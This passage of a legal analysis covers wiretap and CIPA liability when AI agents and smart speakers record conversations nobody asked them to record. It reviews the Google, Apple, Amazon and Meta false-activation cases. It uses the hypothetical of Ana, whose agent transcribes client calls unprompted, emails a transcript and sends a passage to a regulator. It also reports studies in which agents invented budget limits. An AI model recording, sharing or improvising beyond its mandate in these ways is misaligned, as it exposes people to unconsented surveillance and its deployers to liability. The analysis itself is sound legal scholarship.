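Taken strictly, though, Chhabria's reasoning could help the agent's deployer. Live captions appear a moment after the words are spoken, when the other participants have usually heard them, so a defendant could argue that all transcription happens after transit. But at least one court has let a claim over live transcription proceed. In *D'Angelo v. Penny OpCo* (2023), shoppers alleged that a vendor analyzed their chats with JC Penney staff to create live transcripts, and a federal judge in San Diego found that they had adequately alleged reading. The judge ruled only on the allegations, before any evidence about how the software worked.

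Courts also have good reason to treat a conversation differently from a click on a web page. In *Gruber v. Yelp Inc.* (2020), the California Court of Appeal interpreted sections 632 and 632.7 and described a "communication" as a single exchange shared by its participants. If the same meaning applies to section 631, the communication is still under way while the agent transcribes the opening minutes of a call.

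Trial judges remain divided. Another 2025 decision, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called "significant", used reasoning like Chhabria's, but other judges have accepted that near-simultaneous capture is enough. Daily Journal's *Recent rulings narrow reach of CIPA, but broader privacy fight continues* (2026) quotes lawyers who see no clear trend and a law professor who expects appeals courts to bring some clarity in 2027. Someone whose words an agent recorded can avoid much of this dispute by suing under section 632, which does not require that anyone read the conversation in transit.

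### A buffer that the device constantly overwrites

A device that waits for a spoken command has to process sound before the command comes. It typically holds the last few seconds of sound in memory and continuously overwrites them. The law is unsettled on whether the device has acquired or recorded that sound.

The closest California ruling, *Williams v. DDR Media, LLC* (Northern District of California, 2024), concerns typed text. A company called Jornaya received what visitors typed into a web form. Its software held the text in memory for milliseconds and converted it into a hash, a string of characters that nobody can turn back into the original. The text was then overwritten. Judge Susan Illston held that reading requires "some effort at understanding the substantive meaning" of a message and that Jornaya had made no such effort.

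The visitor compared Jornaya to a person who opens someone else's letter, rewrites it in Pig Latin and throws away the original. Illston answered that a human translator understands the words while converting them, whereas the hashing software only applied an algorithm. A buffer that checks sound for one wake word and discards the rest is similar, because it compares patterns and keeps nothing a person could later play.

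The defense is weaker if a person can retrieve the buffer, as with Apple's 15-second transcription feature. The people nearby have finished speaking by the time the wearer presses the button, so either the watch was acquiring their words all along or the wearer took them from storage afterwards. The first description seems better, because pressing the button would produce nothing if the watch had not already captured the speech. Being short does not excuse a recording under section 632, since *Gruber* held that the section forbids recording a conversation "in whole or part".

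### A transcript or summary without audio

Some AI notetakers delete the audio after turning it into text. This makes little difference under the Wiretap Act, because a transcript counts as "contents", as does a summary made from the live conversation.

Section 632 is less clear because it refers to eavesdropping or recording with an "electronic amplifying or recording device." *Gruber* supports a broad interpretation. Yelp recorded only its sales staff's side of their calls with a lawyer and argued that it had not recorded him. The court held that all parties still had to consent, partly because the staff's replies revealed in real time how they understood his words. It would be odd if the statute covered that recording but not a full transcript of what the lawyer said.

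The same judges accepted that a journalist may take handwritten notes, because the statute concerns electronic devices. They declined to decide whether a journalist may take notes with a recording device. They also repeated the distinction from *Ribas* between a listener who later repeats a conversation and a hidden second listener, whether a person or a machine. If Ana writes up a meeting from memory, she is repeating it. An agent that generates a summary during the call is much closer to the second listener, even if its summary is shorter than hers.

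A summary without a transcript may be easier to challenge under section 631 than under section 632. Summarizing a conversation requires some effort at understanding it, which is the test Illston used for reading, but a summary isn't a recording in the usual sense.

### Processing that no human ever hears

Boyden (2012) argues in *Can a Computer Intercept Your Email?* that a computer does not intercept messages under federal law if it scans them without leaving a record of their contents. On his reading of the Act's history, purpose and case law, interception requires "at least the potential for human awareness of the contents". He adds that such scanning doesn't harm privacy under most theories of privacy, and that other laws are better suited to deal with any other harm it causes.

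The view that scanning alone isn't interception is persuasive for a spam filter, since otherwise a provider would need somebody's consent or a statutory exception just to block viruses. Bankston and Stepanovich, in *When Robot Eyes Are Watching You* (2014), reach the opposite conclusion and say machine reading may be worse than human reading. They note the argument that machines work at far greater scale and speed, with perfect memories. This explains why people might want protection from automated scanning, but it doesn't by itself show that Congress provided it by using the word "acquisition".

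Later rulings use a different test. *Williams* and *Doe* agree with Boyden that some automated processing is harmless, but the judges looked at whether the software tried to understand the message, without requiring that a human might see it. In *D'Angelo*, the allegation that software was interpreting chats was enough. Nine months after *Williams*, Illston herself allowed claims under sections 631 and 632 against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant answers telephone orders for restaurants. According to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025), a customer alleged that ConverseNow's servers had captured her name, address and card details during a call. These rulings make Boyden's human-awareness test a risky defense in California, but they don't refute him on the federal Act, because they are California rulings and two of them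 tested only allegations.

Few agents would pass Boyden's test anyway, because he excludes software that keeps a record. He also accepts that disclosing contents to other people clearly violates the federal statute when nobody has consented in advance. An agent that stores a transcript creates the potential for human awareness even if nobody opens the file. An agent that keeps no transcript but acts on what it hears is a harder case. If it cancels an order after a client mentions money trouble, the cancellation could reveal to a person what the client said, so it is doubtful that the agent has left no record.

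### Internet calls after *Guerra*

Section 632.7 appeals to people suing over recorded calls because it doesn't require them to prove that the call was confidential. On June 23, 2026, federal magistrate judge Laurel Beeler sharply limited the section in *Guerra v. Papa John's*. Customers of the pizza chain had complained that a call center run by Cognizant recorded them without consent. The center's staff took calls on computers through an internet phone system.

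Section 632.7 lists five pairings of cellular, cordless and landline telephones. Judge Beeler held that both ends of a call must use a listed device, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026). The customers argued that Cognizant's wired system was in effect a landline, but she answered that a network cable does not turn a laptop into a telephone. They also complained that this left a loophole. She replied that the legislature had dealt with internet calling elsewhere and could have done so here.

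*Guerra* is a trial-level federal ruling on a state statute, so California's courts don't have to follow it. In *Gruber*, a state appeals court had refused to exclude internet phones from section 632.7 without more evidence. The two rulings are compatible, because Yelp had offered almost no information about its system, while Beeler had evidence of what Cognizant's staff used. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave*, written for companies facing these suits, recommends a clear recording notice as the main protection and the internet-phone argument only as a backup.

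The rest of CIPA does not depend on the five pairings:

| Provision | What it forbids | Application to internet calls |
|---|---|---|
| Section 631, first clause | Tapping a telegraph or telephone line | Most federal judges say it does not cover internet communications |
| Section 631, second clause | Reading or learning a message's contents in transit without everyone's consent | Can apply, but judges disagree about what "in transit" requires |
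| Section 632 | Eavesdropping on or recording a confidential communication with a device | Applies, since it covers a "telegraph, telephone, or other device, except a radio" |
| Section 632.7 | Recording a call between listed types of telephone, confidential or not | Does not apply under *Guerra*; *Gruber* left the question open |

*Guerra* therefore leaves section 632 as the main California rule on recording a typical online meeting, and the person suing has to show that the conversation was confidential.

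### Ana's transcripts

Ana's agent intercepted all 30 calls under the federal definition, because it used a computer to capture what her clients said while they were saying it. Her leaving one call doesn't change that, though it matters a great deal for consent. The Californians' strongest claim is under section 632, if they reasonably expected that nobody was recording. They may also have a claim under section 631, because the agent turned their speech into text as they talked. Section 632.7 probably doesn't help them if the meetings ran over the internet. The agent kept transcripts and emailed one of them to everyone on the invitation, which weakens any argument by Ana that no human listened to its audio.

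## What courts decided about smart speakers that recorded by mistake

Capturing speech on a live call is an interception, but the Wiretap Act and California's section 632 apply only to intentional conduct, and Ana never asked for a recording. The closest precedents for a recording that nobody requested come from lawsuits against Google, Apple and Amazon over voice assistants that activated by mistake. Federal judges in California and Washington ruled on these lawsuits between 2020 and 2026.

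### How a wake word works and fails

A voice assistant listens for its wake word in a short buffer of sound that it constantly overwrites. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2020), in the case *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation*, describes Google's assistant according to the plaintiffs. When it detects "Okay Google" or "Hey Google", it starts recording so that it can carry out a command, and it sends the command to Google's servers. Amazon's Alexa works similarly and also sends a fraction of a second of sound from just before the wake word.

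Judge Lasnik observed in *Garner v. Amazon* that Alexa might wake by mistake every day in a home where somebody is named Alexa or drives a Lexus. The case against Apple relied on a 2019 article in *The Guardian*, which reported that the sound of a zip could set off Siri.

After a false activation, the device sends the recording to the company, as it does with real commands. The companies had people check samples of recordings for accuracy. Google said that people reviewed 0.2% of all recordings. The article about Siri reported that contractors sometimes heard medical consultations, business deals and sex. The plaintiffs in all three cases sued over recordings made after false activations, not over the buffer, so the rulings did not decide the buffer's legal status.

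### Google and the known defect

The first complaint against Google relied heavily on an investigative article by VRT NWS, a Belgian broadcaster's news service. VRT NWS had reviewed more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings and identified 153 that came from false activations. These included bedroom conversations, parents talking with their children, and work calls full of private information. Google disputed the article.

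Google argued that a false activation is a malfunction and so can never be an intentional interception. Judge Beth Labson Freeman agreed that the Wiretap Act does not cover accidents, but she doubted that a malfunction is still an accident when the company knows about it and lets it continue. In *Abraham v. County of Greenville* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld a jury's finding of intent after a recording system meant for jail staff picked up judges' conversations. The county knew this might be happening and never told the judges. In *Backhaut v. Apple* (2014), customers alleged that Apple knowingly let a fault keep intercepting their messages and charged $19 to "fix" it.

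Freeman concluded that an interception "may be considered intentional where a defendant is aware of the defect" and does nothing about it, but she said that failing to fix a known defect does not necessarily make an interception intentional. She wrote that a very low error rate might be excusable, since people mishear things too, and that the degree of error would probably matter in deciding what Google had intended. She held only that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to continue on this point.

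Google also relied on the ordinary-course exception for communications providers' equipment, arguing that the Assistant can't work without sending audio to Google and that false activations are incidental to that. Freeman replied that a malfunction does not help the service work. She said it was a question of fact whether false activations are so unavoidable that they count as incidental, and she knew of no case that had applied the exception to a defect.

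The complaint failed anyway, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Google recorded them. None of the 153 recordings was theirs. They also had to show that they reasonably expected privacy when they spoke, but they had said little more than that they used their devices "repeatedly". Three of them had used mobile devices, which people often carry in public. The other two had used a Google Home speaker but did not say where it was. Freeman dismissed the Wiretap Act claim and let them try again, noting that, according to Google, users could look up their own false activations in their accounts.

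The plaintiffs took the advice, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss the Third Consolidated Amended Complaint* (2021). One family found a recording of a "private disciplinary conversation" from September 2018. The mother, Lourdes Galvan, said that all 11 recordings in her phone's account had begun without a hotword. Another plaintiff, Asif Kumandan, said that five of his seven recordings had begun that way, and also complained that a conversation with his wife about barbecue sauce had been recorded. This time Freeman let the section 632 claim and most of the Wiretap Act claim proceed. She left how often false activations happen to a later stage, when both sides would have evidence.

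She also rejected Google's argument that users had agreed to this in its privacy policy. The policy said that Google collected information about users' activity and used it for advertising, but it did not make clear that this included recordings made when nobody had said the hotword or pressed a button.

### Apple and the recordings it kept

*Lopez v. Apple* followed a similar course before Jeffrey White, another judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Apple's Motion to Dismiss* (February 2021) dismissed the complaint because it rested entirely on the *Guardian* article. The article had singled out the Apple Watch and the HomePod speaker as especially prone to false activation, but the plaintiffs owned iPhones.

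White nevertheless addressed Apple's other arguments. Apple said it had intercepted nothing because it was the intended recipient of whatever Siri recorded. He called this meritless, since a patient talking to a doctor intends the doctor, not Apple, to hear.

White found intent a "close" question. The Ninth Circuit had held in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) that the defendant must act deliberately, "with the goal of intercepting" communications. A company that would prefer its devices never to wake by mistake does not obviously have that goal. White noted that Apple reviewed recordings partly to distinguish deliberate activations from accidental ones, presumably to reduce the accidents. He found it hard to see why Apple would deliberately allow false activations and then use the recordings to prevent them. He still followed Freeman and held that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged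 intent, because Apple allegedly knew of the false activations and sent the recordings to contractors instead of deleting them.

The plaintiffs amended their complaint to add details. One said that Siri had switched itself on during a private conversation in his bedroom. Another said he had talked to his doctor near his device and then seen advertisements for a drug for his condition. In September 2021, Judge White let the Wiretap Act and section 632 claims go ahead in a second order (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021). He ruled that the plaintiffs didn't have to reveal what they had said, because the private setting was enough to show that they expected privacy.

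Apple pointed out that Siri alerts users when it activates. White didn't accept that these alerts showed the recordings were an innocent mistake or that users had consented to them. Noticing that Siri has activated isn't the same as agreeing to be recorded. The plaintiffs also might not have noticed every activation, and Siri might already have been recording when they did. Apple later settled the case for about $95 million, according to Fordham University.

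Both judges relied partly on what the companies did with the recordings afterwards. But the Act requires the interception itself to be intentional, and keeping a recording can't change what anyone intended when the device made it. The reasoning makes more sense when applied to later recordings. If a company discovers a false activation, keeps the audio and uses it, that is some evidence that the company is content to let it happen again.

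### How often Alexa wakes by mistake

*Garner* went further than the other two cases. By March 2026 both sides had gathered evidence, and Amazon was asking Judge Lasnik to decide the case without a trial. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington had before it several figures for how often Alexa wakes by mistake, and at first sight they seem to disagree:

- An Alexa device decides whether to wake about 2.4 million times a month, and about one in every million of those decisions is a false wake.
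- A device has between one and three false wakes a month on average.
- About 1 in every 100 recordings comes from a false wake.

The first two figures agree, since a device that makes 2.4 million decisions a month and gets one in a million wrong will wake by mistake about 2.4 times a month. The 1% figure is much higher because it is a share of recordings only, and nearly all of the 2.4 million decisions are not to wake. If 2.4 false wakes make up 1% of a device's recordings, the device makes about 240 recordings a month, or eight a day, which is plausible for a household that uses Alexa regularly.

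These are averages, and the share of recordings made by mistake also depends on how much people use the device. For someone who never talks to an assistant, every recording is a mistake, which may explain why Galvan's share was 100%. VRT NWS's 153 recordings would be as much as 15% of the total, but nothing in Freeman's account suggests that they were a random sample.

Whether the error seems excusable could depend on which rate a court uses. One in a million sounds negligible, while one to three recordings a month is 12 to 36 a year in one home, and the plaintiffs' evidence suggested hundreds of millions across all devices. Amazon called false wakes "exceedingly rare" internally but declined to describe them publicly even as "very rare", because most people would eventually experience one. Lasnik used the 1% figure when he discussed intent, which is sensible because the millions of times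 a device correctly did not activate do little to help a person who complains about a recording.

### Who could still sue Amazon

By the time of the ruling, the outcome depended largely on who had registered the device.

| Plaintiff | Who registered the device | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kaeli Garner and Ronald Johnson | They did | Lost their wiretap claims |
| Michael McNealy (New Hampshire) | His wife, on his behalf | Lost his wiretap claims |
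| Lorlie Tesoriero (Washington) | Her husband | Can pursue her federal claim, and her state claim for false wakes before she sued |
| Ricky Babani (Florida) and Caron Watkins (Maryland) | Someone else in the household | Can pursue federal and state claims over false wakes |

**Registered users.** Customers who set up a device had accepted Amazon's terms, and Lasnik had dismissed their wiretap claims earlier in the case. Their remaining claim, that Amazon had deceived them, also failed. Amazon had told them during registration that false wakes occur. Lasnik was willing to assume that some of Amazon's other statements were misleading, including its promise to delete recordings on request, but the plaintiffs offered no evidence that they had read those statements. None claimed to have tried to delete a recording, and no human had reviewed their false wakes.

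Google's users did better because Freeman found its policy too vague about recordings made without a hotword. She was also ruling only on allegations. The comparison suggests that a company can protect itself from lawsuits by its customers if it tells them plainly, when they sign up, that the device may record by mistake.

McNealy had not registered the device, but he and his wife had bought it together. He had let her use his name and do anything she wanted on his behalf with electronic equipment, and she had programmed features he requested. Lasnik held McNealy to the terms his wife had accepted, applying the ordinary law of agency, under which an authorized person's acts bind the person who gave the authority.

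Tesoriero had said that she wasn't technically minded and left such things to her husband. Amazon argued that this gave him the same authority. Lasnik thought her remark could be read that way, but she had made it while explaining who unpacked and assembled the device. There was no evidence that she had been involved in buying it. Under Washington law, marriage alone did not make her husband her agent.

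Amazon also claimed that its terms bound "all other persons who use Alexa under your account". Lasnik refused to enforce this against Tesoriero, Babani and Watkins, household members who had never registered. They were suing under wiretapping statutes, not Amazon's contract, and using an appliance that somebody else bought does not bind a person to the buyer's agreement.

### Why using Alexa after suing counted as consent

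Amazon argued that Tesoriero had consented to recording by living with an Alexa device. It relied on *State v. Townsend* (2002), in which the Washington Supreme Court held that a man had consented to having his emails and chat messages recorded because he knew the technology would, or could, record them.

Lasnik accepted the comparison for commands, because someone who speaks to Alexa is using a device that has to record the command to work. But a false wake records people who are talking to each other and not using any technology. Amazon's published policies did not settle the matter either, because Tesoriero had never had to read or accept them.

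She could still have consented if she actually knew about false wakes. She knew that Alexa responded to its wake word, and she had created a voice profile so that it would understand her accent. Lasnik held that neither fact proved she knew it could record her other conversations. But when she sued in 2021, her complaint described the problem. She kept living near the device and using it, so under *Townsend* she had impliedly consented to any later recordings.

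The ruling follows from a rule that treats knowledge as consent, but the result is uncomfortable because Tesoriero lost protection by learning enough to complain. To keep it, she would have had to stop using the device and perhaps persuade her husband to remove it from their home. The ruling is limited to Washington law. It is easier to reconcile with *Lopez* than it first appears, because Apple's customers had noticed Siri waking on particular occasions, whereas Tesoriero had described the whole practice in a lawsuit and kept living with the device.

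### Accident under Washington law, intent under federal law

Washington's statute forbids recording a private conversation with a device "designed to record or transmit" it. Amazon argued that Alexa was not designed to record conversations meant for other people. Judge Lasnik answered that Alexa was designed to record and transmit speech, and that Amazon couldn't defeat the claim by showing that it had recorded the wrong speech by accident. He cited *State v. Smith*, a 2017 Washington Supreme Court decision.

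Amazon had more success with the word "conversation". Washington courts do not count a recording as a conversation if it consists mainly of unintelligible or nonverbal sounds, and Amazon said that false wakes often produced such recordings. Lasnik thought the argument had some merit but did not cover every false wake, so someone would have to review Tesoriero's recordings one by one. An agent's transcript of an hour-long meeting would not raise this difficulty.

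The federal claim does require intent, and Judge Lasnik left the fact finder, usually a jury, to decide case by case whether the interceptions were intentional. He noted that Amazon had sold recording devices for people's homes while knowing that about 1% of their recordings came from false wakes. The fact finder would also decide whether the household members should have known, before they sued, that the device might record them.

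That was a significant loss for Amazon, which had asked him to rule that false wakes are unintentional as a matter of law. But he did not say that knowing about the defect is enough, or what a jury would have to find, so the conflict between Freeman's rule and *Christensen* remains unresolved. Amazon might well win if the jury is told to look for a goal of intercepting speech, but might not if the jury is told to look for a known fault that Amazon tolerated.

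### The lawsuit over Meta's glasses

*Big surprise* (Keverenge, October 13, 2026) reported complaints from a few owners of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which respond to "Hey Meta". One owner said that three pairs had captured ordinary conversations without the phrase, even though the setting that allows this was off. The owner said that audio and transcripts had appeared in the Meta AI app and that the problem began after a recent software update.

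Keverenge's publication had not reproduced the fault and saw no evidence that it was widespread. Meta told the publication that "this issue has been resolved". TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026) noted that Meta had not explained the cause. The headline's "admits" is stronger than anything in Meta's statement, although saying that the issue was resolved implies that there was one.

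Within days, a user sued Meta in a California federal court. According to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*, he alleges that his glasses recorded several of his conversations although he had not said the trigger words. The case, *Subia v. Meta Platforms*, is a proposed class action under California's wiretapping law (Levine 2026, *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit*). A separate lawsuit accuses Meta of using the glasses to train its AI (Hong 2026, *‘Feeding the beast’*).

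Under the reasoning in the Google and Apple cases, the outcome will depend largely on when Meta learned of the fault and what it did next. If a software update caused the fault and Meta fixed it promptly, Meta is in a better position than a company that tolerated false activations for years. It would still have to explain what it did with the recordings it already had. The user will also have to show where he was when the glasses recorded him, because Freeman's point about phones also applies to glasses worn in the street.

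### From speakers to agents

The known-defect rule is the part of these cases most likely to matter for agents. A business that learns its software records people unprompted, and leaves it running, will find it hard to argue that later recordings were accidental. The cases against Google and Apple also suggest that, as a precaution, a business should delete unrequested recordings when it discovers them and not use them.

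People recorded by an agent would find it easier to prove their case. The Google and Apple plaintiffs lost their first attempts because they couldn't show that a device had recorded them in private. An agent's transcript usually includes names and a date. The federal claim also doesn't require a reasonable expectation of privacy for speech on a call.

Freeman's tolerance for a small error rate applies poorly to AI agents because it assumes that the software is meant to do one thing and occasionally does another. A notetaker that joins every meeting on a calendar has no error rate in this sense, because its settings provide for each recording. If nobody wanted those recordings, the fault lies in the settings and affects every call.

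The bigger difference is that a false activation is a malfunction, in which Alexa records because it has misidentified a word. An agent may identify everything correctly and record because a transcript would help with its task. The company then can't easily plead an accident or argue, as Google did, that the recording was an unavoidable side effect.

Yet the same fact could make intent harder to prove. Amazon, Google and Apple allegedly knew about a specific fault that had recurred many times. An agent that decides to record for a reason nobody anticipated may be doing so for the first time, so no earlier incident would have warned anyone. In the speaker cases, courts inferred intent from what people at a company knew and tolerated. No court treated the device's own processing as an intention, or explained how to do so when software has, in some sense, chosen to record.

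The defendants also differ. Google, Apple and Amazon designed the software, ran the servers and kept the audio, so it was fairly easy to identify whose knowledge counted. With a meeting agent, the developer may know how often the agent records without being asked while the deployer does not, or the deployer may have transcripts that the developer never sees.

### When Ana learned of the transcripts

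Under these cases, the most important fact about Ana's 30 calls is when she learned that her agent was transcribing them. She has a good argument that she did not intend the first recording. If she then found the transcript and let the agent join the remaining 29 calls, a client could compare her to Greenville County, which knew what its equipment might be picking up and never told the judges. Her position would be better if she had instead changed the setting and deleted the file.

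Any terms Ana accepted when she set up the agent would not bind her clients, under the same reasoning that protected Tesoriero. Clients would not have agreed to a recording just by seeing an unfamiliar name in the list of participants. Those who received the emailed transcript have a weaker claim over any later call, because they then knew what the agent did, and under Washington's rule a person who knows about the recording and keeps talking may have consented. The speaker cases have no parallel to the passage the agent sent to a regulator. The agent had not misheard anything, and unless it had done something similar before, Ana had no known defect to fix.

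## Who is responsible when an agent decides to record

Unlike a smart speaker, an agent that starts recording because a transcript would help with its task may involve several people and companies, perhaps none of whom wanted the recording. Besides the deployer, the developer and the vendor, there may be a separate user who gives the agent its tasks, such as an employee of the deployer. A plaintiff under the Wiretap Act must show that at least one of them intentionally intercepted the conversation.

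### "Person" and "intentionally"

The Act's main prohibition covers "any person" who "intentionally intercepts" a communication. In the official text on GovInfo, the definition of "person" includes an "employee, or agent of the United States or any State", where "agent" means somebody who acts for a government. *1048. Definition—"Person"*, from the U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual for prosecutors, quotes a 1968 Senate report that excludes only "the governmental units themselves" from the definition.

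That exclusion leaves a gap if a police department's software starts recording by itself and no officer intended it, because neither the department nor the software would be a "person". The gap doesn't cover companies, since corporations count as persons, but a company's intention still has to come from the people who work for it.

The Act sets a demanding standard by requiring that a person act "intentionally", the word Congress used to replace "willfully" in 1986. A deployer who carelessly lets an agent record does not intend the recording. On the wording of the Act, neither does a reckless deployer, who knows of a serious risk that the agent will record and takes it anyway.

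The closest appeals court decision to this question on AI agents is about hacking. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on August 4, 2026, as the first federal appeals court ruling on agentic AI and federal law. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon won a preliminary injunction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses certain computers without authorization. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held that "whoever" means a person. The court considered the assistant only a tool and the user the one accessing Amazon, so it lifted the injunction.

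A court that interpreted the Wiretap Act in the same way would look for the person who used the tool. That person is harder to identify when an agent acts without being asked, as Ana's did when it transcribed. Perplexity's customers had told its assistant to shop, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the Ninth Circuit as saying that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on directions from the user and instructions from Perplexity.

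The decision also helps a transcription vendor less than it seems to. Under the decision, "accessing" Amazon's computers meant gaining entry to them, and Perplexity had not done that merely by receiving screenshots from its users' browsers. Intercepting a conversation, however, means acquiring its contents, which a vendor does when it receives the audio of a live call.

*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) proposes that courts ask for whom an agent was acting. Courts would presume that an agent carrying out a user's task has the user's permissions. They would also ask whether the user had the required intent, unless the company providing the agent had used the access for its own purposes. In a hacking case, this presumption protects both the user and the company, because the user was allowed to enter the store. In a wiretapping case, it would hurt the user by making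 her appear to have intended a recording she never asked for. Wu wrote only about the hacking statute, and courts would have good reason not to apply the presumption unchanged to recordings.

### Recording by design or by default

The simplest way to prove intent is to show that someone chose a setting that makes the agent record. The plaintiff shouldn't have to prove that they had the particular conversation in mind. A shopkeeper who hides a running tape recorder under the counter intends to record the next customer without knowing who that will be, and a deployer who selects "transcribe every meeting" is in much the same position.

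Default settings are harder because the person who chose the setting may not be the one who acquires the speech. A developer that ships an agent with transcription switched on clearly wants calls to be transcribed. But if the audio never reaches the developer, it can argue that it only supplied software and took no part in the interception. The deployer put the agent on the call, but she may never have opened the settings page, which is carelessness rather than intent.

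The vendor is the easiest target, since it designed its service to take in speech and then received it. In August 2026, Judge Eumi K. Lee let wiretapping claims proceed against Otter.ai, whose notetaker recorded the hospital rounds in Ontario. According to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026), she found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an injury from having private conversations recorded, transcribed and retained without consent. She was ruling on allegations, so Otter can still contest the facts. The Act may also give vendors defenses. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (January 2026), available on Justia, the defendants relied on statutory exceptions, and both the vendor and its customer escaped federal liability.

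This theory fails when there was no setting for recording. Suppose a developer gives an agent a general set of tools, and the agent uses the transcription tool because a client is speaking quickly. Hidden instructions from the developer, such as "keep a full record of client discussions", would be good evidence of intent. Without such evidence, the plaintiff can prove only that the developer built software that can choose which tools to use.

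### Knowing that the agent keeps recording

Even without the setting, a defendant may still be liable if the plaintiff proves that the defendant knew the agent was recording people and kept using or supplying it anyway. Judges in the smart-speaker cases disagreed about whether tolerating a known fault is enough, because the Ninth Circuit's *Christensen* decision requires the defendant to have had the goal of intercepting communications.

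Tort law defines intent more broadly. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, someone who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain is treated as having wanted it. The California Supreme Court adopted a similar test for section 632 in *People v. Superior Court* (1969), holding that a person intends to record a confidential conversation if he knows to a substantial certainty that his equipment will do so. A deployer who has seen transcripts from her last ten calls would have trouble denying intent under that test. Under *Christensen*, she could still argue that recording was never her goal and that she found the transcripts a nuisance.

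Developers usually know only in general terms how their agents behave. A developer might know from its records that its agent starts transcribing without being asked in 1% of meetings. It would be practically certain that some recordings will occur, but not that any particular person will be recorded. Car manufacturers are just as certain that some of their cars will hit pedestrians, and nobody says that they intend the collisions. The comparison weakens if the developer could have easily removed the behavior but kept it because customers liked the transcripts.

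Some defendants may avoid finding out whether their agents are recording. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points to the doctrine of willful blindness, under which courts treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as having it. A deployer who suspects that her agent is recording and turns off its activity log to avoid confirming it could fall under this doctrine. A deployer who simply never opens the log probably doesn't, because the doctrine requires her to have known that recording was highly probable.

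Gervais and Nay also ran experiments on what agents do with broad instructions. In one, agents that repeatedly failed to reach a goal kept trying new methods. In another, agents negotiating a deal invented budget limits that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay conclude that deployers will find it increasingly hard to claim that such conduct surprised them. That is a good argument that deployers are reckless, but the Wiretap Act requires intent, and a deployer can know that agents improvise without knowing that a particular agent will record a particular client.

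### Procuring an interception

The Act also punishes anyone who "procures any other person to intercept" a communication. A deployer who sends an agent into a meeting does not procure "any other person" by doing so, because software isn't a person. The phrase applies only if a company behind the software does the intercepting. A prosecutor could then argue that the deployer procured the vendor's interception by signing up for its service, but would have to prove that she meant the vendor to intercept, and that intent is again missing if she never wanted a recording.

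Private plaintiffs face a further obstacle because most courts do not allow civil suits for "aiding and abetting" or "procuring" an interception, according to *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (Cahoy, 2026). In *Nichols v. PeaceHealth* (March 4, 2026), a woman alleged that a health company's website used another firm's software to capture visitors' activity, including details of medical appointments, for advertising. The federal court in western Washington rejected her procurement theory for that reason. Judge John Chun of the same court rejected a similar claim against the clinic company ZoomCare, according to *ZoomCare Defeats Privacy Class Suit Over Use of Google Analytics* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

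The Act's history supports the majority view. Before 1986, the section on civil suits mentioned people who procure an interception. Since then, it has instead allowed recovery from the person or entity that "engaged in that violation". The change is hard to explain if Congress wanted procurers to remain open to private suits, although one could argue that a procurer also engages in a violation, since procuring is still a crime.

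California's section 631 is more favorable to plaintiffs. It expressly covers anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" another person to commit one of the section's other violations. A deployer who hires a vendor to read her clients' words in transit could be liable for employing that vendor. The other party must be a person, so the clause would not apply to an agent that ran entirely on the deployer's own computer.

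### Treating the agent as an employee

Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer didn't know about or want them. The doctrine seems to fit Ana's situation. If a human assistant had secretly taped her clients to make better notes, the clients could argue that Ana is liable.

Under the law of agency, software is not an agent. Section 1.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency defines who can be a principal or an agent, and its commentary, which Wu quotes, states that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program cannot hold rights or owe obligations. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives two further reasons not to treat software as an agent. An agency relationship requires both sides to agree to it, which software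 can't do. The law also disciplines human agents through lost pay and lawsuits, which don't deter a program.

Courts could still borrow the doctrine by analogy. They would ask whether the recording served the deployer's purposes, since an employer is not liable for an employee's independent course of conduct that serves none of the employer's purposes. Gervais and Nay think an agent's autonomy strengthens the case for liability, because someone who delegates broad discretion accepts the risk of how it will be used. A deployer who tells an agent to "handle my meetings however you think best" has delegated broad discretion.

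The analogy between an agent and an employee fails on intent. An employer is liable for an employee's intentional wrong because the employee intended it. If software has no intentions, there is no intentional interception to attribute to the deployer. If the software is instead an instrument, like a tape recorder, the recording is the deployer's own act. Either way, the plaintiff still has to prove that the deployer intended the interception.

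The law on an agent's authority may help to show what a deployer wanted, but it doesn't solve this problem. Desai and Riedl describe an assistant whose boss tells her to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. She picks a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. She probably has implied authority to do so, because a reasonable person in her place would think the boss had agreed to it. By the same test, an assistant told to manage meetings could reasonably take notes, but it is much less likely that she could reasonably believe she had permission to tape clients secretly where that is a crime.

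A large company is more exposed to liability than an individual. Gervais and Nay point out that courts sometimes combine what different employees knew and attribute all of it to the company. If IT staff know that the agents transcribe calls and sales staff know that clients haven't agreed, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew both facts. Whether this combined knowledge amounts to intent is open to dispute, but the argument doesn't apply to an individual deployer such as Ana, who has no departments whose knowledge could be combined.

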